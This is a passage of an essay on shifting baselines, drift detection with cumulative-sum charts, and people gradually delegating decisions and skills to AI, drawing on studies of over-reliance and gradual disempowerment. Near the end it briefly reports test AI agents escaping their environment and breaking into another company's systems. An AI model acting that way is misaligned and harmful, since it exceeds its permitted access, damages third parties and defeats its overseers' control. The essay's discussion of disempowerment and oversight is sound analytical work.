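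Researchers could narrow the uncertainty about how slow a change must be by comparing cities that reached the same number of cameras at different speeds. They would need to ask residents how many streets should have cameras, rather than whether the present number is about right. If residents' whole standard adapts, those in the city that added cameras slowly should want almost as many as they have. If part of the standard stays fixed, they should want noticeably fewer, and the difference should grow with the total number added.

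### A test with a fixed baseline

Factories have the same difficulty with machines that drift slowly out of adjustment, since each day's output looks much like the day before's. In 1954 E. S. Page, of the University of Cambridge, published a remedy called the cumulative sum test. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes its main use as detecting a gradual shift or trend. The inspector keeps a running total, C:

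C = max(0, previous C + x − (T + K))

Here x is the latest reading, T is the fixed target, and K is the allowance, the amount above target that the inspector ignores. Readings above T + K add to the total, readings below it subtract, and the total never falls below zero. When the total passes a limit H, the inspector stops the machine.

Suppose the city sets T at 20 streets, K at 2 and H at 10, and adds one street a year.

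| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets with cameras | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Running total (C) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The alarm comes in year 7, at 27 streets. Residents whose whole standard adapts would never object to the same change, and residents with a partly fixed standard would take 30 years to object. If the city added only one street every ten years, the alarm would still come, in year 40, at 24 streets. The test has no critical rate below which a steady increase escapes it, because the formula adds up small excesses and never discounts old ones. The only lasting increase it does not detect is one that stays within the allowance, here up to 22 streets.

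The allowance and the limit have to balance missed changes against false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, advises setting the allowance at half the shift the inspector wants to detect quickly. With a limit of five times the normal variation in the readings, a machine that has not drifted then sets off a false alarm about once in 465 readings on average. Camera counts do not vary at random as machine readings do, so a city could set both numbers lower. It would still have to decide what counts as a camera, and someone would have to act on the alarm.

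The choice of target is political. A council that disliked the alarms could make the current number the new target after each election and restart the running total from zero. With elections every four years, the total in the table would reach only 3 before each reset, and the city could add one street a year indefinitely without setting off an alarm.

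## Step-by-step delegation to AI

Nobody counts the decisions that people hand to AI systems. An employee may let a chatbot draft one awkward email, then most emails, and later let it send the routine ones unread. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for a strong form of reliance, in which a person bases an important decision on a system's answer with little checking or thought. Asking a chatbot about a symptom is not delegation in this sense, but skipping the doctor because of its answer probably is. They call the evidence for this kind of delegation uneven, because most studies ask about intentions and habits instead of observing decisions. The figures on how fast delegation is growing therefore mostly describe tasks rather than important decisions.

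### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%.

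If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less. People's deliberate influence would weaken too, since a strike achieves little against a company that can replace the strikers with software. Institutions would increasingly follow other incentives, such as growth, and AI systems would act on those incentives more effectively than people did. Problems in one area would also spread to others. For example, a company that AI has made rich can spend money to influence politics and public opinion, and the resulting policies can make it richer still.

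In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. The milder version would be hard to detect from the evidence that usually alerts voters, because incomes would be rising and surveys of life satisfaction might show no problem.

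Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "Not necessarily", mainly because they think coordination would fail. People might try to protect their economic power through the state, but the companies replacing them would be pushing the state in the other direction. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer taxed. In thermostatic terms, people would still ask for less, but the government would have stopped responding. A shifting baseline would add an earlier failure, because people might never ask. The argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on this, but it is stronger with it.

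The argument depends on AI being able to replace people at nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. The argument also depends on competition defeating anyone who holds back from using AI, and on laws failing to preserve human influence after labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect each of these but do not estimate how likely they are.

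Handing over tasks is also different from handing over control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A manager who delegates the accounts still controls the firm if she decides what it is for, and the paper stresses that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. But if people come to want whatever their systems provide, their goals will be foregone conclusions. By this definition they will have lost control, though they will not feel frustrated because they will always seem to be getting what they want.

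### How fast delegation is growing

Google said in October 2024 that AI had written about 25% of its new code, and in April 2026 that the share had reached 75%. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al.) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its launch. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on how often people hand over a whole task instead of working through it with the chatbot. Anthropic calls this automation.

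| What the figure counts | Change | Points a year | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code at Google that AI wrote | 25% to 75%, October 2024 to April 2026 | 33 | People who follow Google's announcements |
| US firms that use AI | 18% to 22%, November 2025 to July 2026 | 6 | Anyone who looks up the survey |
| Claude conversations that hand over a task | 41% to 45%, January to November 2025 | 5 | Readers of Anthropic's research |
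| Adults worldwide who have adopted ChatGPT | 0% to 10%, November 2022 to July 2025 | 4 | Friends and colleagues of users |

These changes are much faster than the rise in the top 1%'s share of American income. But none of the four figures measures how much control people have given up. Engineers at Google review the code that AI writes, but the percentage doesn't measure how carefully they do it. The Census survey counts a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot the same as a firm where software answers every customer. Firms could therefore delegate more to AI even after the share of firms using it has stopped rising.

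People also can't rely on consequences to notice the change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI use to official Danish employment records. Most employers in the affected occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported higher productivity and new tasks. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. A Danish voter who judged by pay and working time would have concluded that nothing had changed, though employers were already reorganising the work.

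### Delegating more with practice

Practice with an AI system does not always teach people when to accept its answers and when to overrule them. In *The Dependency Dilemma*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2026) gave people a machine-learning system that made predictions to help with repeated decisions. According to Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, participants followed the predictions more often as the rounds went on and became less likely to overrule wrong ones. When the researchers took the system away without warning, participants did worse than a control group that had never had it.

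Some participants happened to see the system make a mistake early on. They relied on it much less afterwards and did as well as the control group once it was gone. This suggests that a long run of apparent success causes the damage, and that an early, visible failure can prevent it. A system that rarely fails at first may therefore harm its users' judgement more than one that fails often. In an earlier paper, *The effects of discontinuing machine learning decision support* (2022), Bauer and others had recommended telling users plainly that such systems are imperfect.

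Smaller studies of newer systems have found a similar pattern. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people used an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to plan and coordinate work. Their rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. One participant said they would intervene more at first but let the agent act alone once it had shown it could do the job consistently.

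*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports another experiment, in which the odds that people chose a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive task. That would multiply the odds by about 3.3 from the first task to the seventh. Their trust in the system showed no such trend, so they may have delegated more without trusting it more. The researchers call the result exploratory because participants may simply have been getting tired.

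Claude Code is an Anthropic product that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces Anthropic's finding that, in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were gradually allowing it to do more on its own, not only responding to better technology.

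According to further Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls this increase small.

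Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action and step in when something goes wrong. That could be better supervision than approving a hundred actions without reading them, or it could mean that users catch the obvious mistakes and miss the rest. The rate of interruptions doesn't show which is true. Bauer and colleagues could tell the difference because they knew which predictions were wrong. Anthropic's comparison also includes only people who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions, and anyone who distrusted it had probably left. The product asks for permission at every step unless users change the setting, according to the Greek Courier's copy of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the shift may be people discovering a setting they would have liked from the start.

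WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* describes a study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months. Their willingness to delegate tasks to AI fell, especially for tasks that mattered to them personally, but stayed about level for professional writing. This is evidence against a general drift toward delegation, and it suggests that people are more inclined to resist delegating personal tasks than work tasks. But the study measured willingness, and people may still delegate tasks at work that they say they would rather not.

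### Losing the skill to compare

Someone who has stopped practising a skill has a harder time judging whether a system does it well. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%, even though there was no penalty for wrong answers.

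The first experiment may have exaggerated the difference, because the rules for excluding weak participants worked less well in the AI group. In a second experiment that fixed this, the gap in solving was smaller (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance. Most of the harm seemed to occur among the 61% who had mainly asked the assistant for answers. People who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI, although participants chose how to use it.

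Kuhn and colleagues report one explanation for the skipping, which is that after getting instant answers, people expect problems to take little effort, so ordinary effort feels excessive. If so, their reference point had shifted after only about ten minutes of help.

Over longer periods, better results can hide the loss from parents who look only at homework. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the work took 30% less time, but their scores in closed-book monthly exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24% respectively, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. The students chose whether and when to use AI, so some of the difference may have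 other causes.

Knowing about the harm may not be enough to prevent it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that learners who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked practised less, even when they knew it was bad for their learning.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how skill and delegation affect each other. Let s be a person's skill and q the AI system's, both between 0 and 1, and let w be the share of work that the person delegates. In their main version:

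ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − w)(1 − s) − kws]

dw/dt = cw(1 − w)[(1 − s)² − (1 − q)²]

In the first equation, working alone raises skill and delegating lets it decay, and k sets the strength of the decay. In the second, (1 − s)² and (1 − q)² measure how far the person's work and the system's work fall short of perfect. The person delegates more whenever the system does better than they do, and c sets how quickly they adjust.

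Suppose the system's skill is 0.5, the person's is 0.4, and the person delegates 30% of the work. With k at 2 and c at 3, the average shortfall immediately drops from 0.36 to 0.33, so delegating helps at first. The person's skill rises slightly and then starts to fall, because they practise less and less. As it falls, the system looks better by comparison, and they delegate more. They end up delegating everything, with no skill of their own and a shortfall of 0.25. Without AI, practice would eventually have brought the shortfall close to zero.

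If the same person had kept delegation fixed at 30%, their skill would have settled at about 0.54, higher than where it started. In the model, the damage comes from letting delegation depend on a comparison with the person's own present work, because delegation lowers the ability that serves as the baseline. Someone who started with slightly more skill or slightly less reliance can end at the opposite extreme, delegating nothing and becoming fully skilled, which is why Huang and Vishnoi describe the process as path-dependent.

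Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI system enlarges the set of starting points that lead to lost skill and makes the short-run gains last longer, which delays the warning. But the final shortfall is smaller with a very good system. With q at 0.9, it would be only 0.01, and the person would suffer mainly if the system failed, disappeared or needed someone to check it. They did not fit the model to data, and people rarely lose a skill completely. The pattern held when they changed several assumptions, for instance by letting people learn from work they delegate.

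### Drift inside AI companies

AI developers could get used to risk in the same way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without bad intentions, because people gradually come to accept a breach of the rules as normal when it causes no disaster.

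Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms, which they illustrate with three disasters and then look for in AI companies.

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | *Challenger*'s launch had already slipped several times | Rivalry between a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Earlier shuttle flights had survived seal damage | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer |
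| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff handled faults informally and seldom reported them | Safety teams may find problems but lack the authority to stop a release |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the official safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in the comparison. They chose cases that investigators had documented thoroughly, so all three ended in disaster. The cases show how drift can lead to an accident, but not how often organisations drift without one or correct themselves in time. They call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical" and write that "consistency is not proof". The resignations of safety researchers and the revisions to companies' safety policies fit normalization, but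 they also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. AI researchers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

One proposed way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting is to look at how their safety policies change. If they are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the changes should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and the policies should make more allowances for what competitors do.

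Anthropic's safety policy is an obvious test case. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy also committed the company to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

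This looks more like drift than learning under Barkett and colleagues' test. The new condition concerns competitors, and it replaced a stricter rule. By its own account, Anthropic learned about its rivals, not about whether its models were safer. Its reasoning could still be right, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But the test needs a series of revisions from several companies, so one change can't establish a trend.

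The change also differed from the shuttle seals. Anthropic made it deliberately, announced it and gave reasons, whereas normalization usually happens through decisions that nobody thinks of as changing a rule. The company had published both versions of the policy, so journalists could compare them. The written promise gave outsiders a fixed standard for judging the change, though it didn't stop the company from making it. Someone who first reads the policy in 2027 may still take the 2026 version as normal.

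### Whether the public would object

People mostly delegate to AI by private choice, so the public often has no policy to judge. Residents can blame the council for the number of cameras in their city, but nobody decides how many people ask a chatbot for legal advice. Pollsters can ask whether the government should regulate AI more, but a person could want strict rules for AI companies and still delegate more each month. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that these interactions are largely private and unobserved, so users don't know whether others are delegating more or less.

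Delegating to AI is also convenient. In the experiments with share prices, people got used to gains faster than to losses. If the same holds for saved time, users would soon treat the help as normal and feel its removal as a loss. Someone who has forgotten how to do the task would have another reason to keep delegating. Others may dislike their dependence but say nothing because their employer requires them to use AI, which would be a form of resignation.

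Using AI may also change what people want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about which everyday activities they would hand to AI. Those who already used AI more wanted more automation. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it, so one survey can't show whether the use or the preference came first. Most participants were already familiar with chatbots, and the scenarios were hypothetical.

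The speed of change in AI is the best reason to expect a public reaction. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and many people first encountered this kind of AI within a few months of one another. In Pew Research Center's polls, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The rise shows that people react to sudden change, but concern levelled off while use kept growing. People's sense of what is normal may have shifted as AI advanced, or nearly everyone inclined to worry may already have been worried. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so it would miss growing alarm among those already concerned.

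Incidents could set off a public reaction even if gradual change does not. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Such an event might show the public, before everyone depends on these systems, that they can fail, as early errors did for Bauer and colleagues' participants. But this was a security failure at an AI company, and voters who demanded tighter control of such tests might see no connection with the chatbot that writes their emails.

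The critical rate gives a rough idea of how much the speed matters. Suppose people were content with the initial level of AI use in American firms, know the true figure as it rises, and object when it is ten points above what they want. The share of firms using AI is growing by about 6 points a year. The table shows when people would object if their standard adapts at 0.2 a year, as in the camera example, or at about 0.7 a year, which matches the one-year half-life Cummings and Mahoney estimated for inflation.

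| Speed of the change | Adaptation rate 0.2 | Adaptation rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (US firms using AI) | After about 2 years | Never, because the gap settles at about 9 points |
| 33 points a year (AI's share of Google's new code) | After about 4 months | After about 4 months |

Google's rate is far above the critical rate in both cases. The rate for firms is above it in one case and below it in the other. Nobody has measured which adaptation rate is more accurate, and the ten-point threshold is also a guess.

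The weakest assumption is probably that people know the figure. Few Americans could say what share of firms use AI, and only people who follow the industry would know AI's share of Google's code. The Google figure also can't keep rising at that speed, since it can rise only 25 more points. If the public reacts to what it can see, what matters is the speed of visible changes, such as automated phone lines or job losses, and the Danish results show very little movement in these. If part of people's standard never adapts, they would eventually object even to the slower change, but perhaps only after the skills needed to reverse it had been lost.

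### Recording a baseline in advance

Since people's standards may shift, several researchers want fixed measurements. According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating how disempowered people have become, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's own influence. Barkett and colleagues want researchers to collect every version of the companies' safety policies and track which way they change. They also recommend requiring new evidence of safety for each generation of systems, so that earlier releases without accidents do not count as proof. For individual users, Kuhn and colleagues suggest keeping delegation reversible, with tools that people can switch off for a while or that periodically require them to work unaided.

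An organisation could combine these ideas. For example, a benefits office that plans to use software to recommend which claims to approve could first record how many claims staff decide themselves and how accurately. Each year afterwards, staff would decide a small sample of claims without the software, and the office would slip a few deliberately wrong recommendations into the rest. If staff overruled fewer recommendations, the software might have improved or the staff might have stopped paying attention. The planted errors would show which, and the unaided sample would show whether the office could still manage without the software. A running total like the one factories use could then reveal a slow decline.

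The office should also ask people what they want before they get used to the new system. Staff and claimants could say which decisions a person should always make, and the office could show them their earlier answers when it asked again. They might still change their minds for good reasons, for example if the software turned out to be fairer than the staff. The earlier answers would not be binding, but anyone who changed their mind would have to decide whether they had learned something or had only got used to the software.

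What people do without AI has to be measured early. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that researchers may no longer be able to find human behaviour that AI has not already influenced. Most participants in the survey of 289 Americans were already familiar with chatbots when it was conducted. Schools are better placed because closed-book exams were already measuring what students could do alone, which allowed Strömberg and colleagues to see a decline that did not show in homework scores.

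Whoever keeps the record also needs some independence from the organisation the record describes. A company can revise its own safety policy, and an office under pressure to save money can drop the unaided sample as a waste of time. An outside body, such as an auditor or a national statistics agency, could keep the original figures and publish each year's results beside them. It could not force anyone to return to the earlier level, but people who had never known that level could find out what it was.
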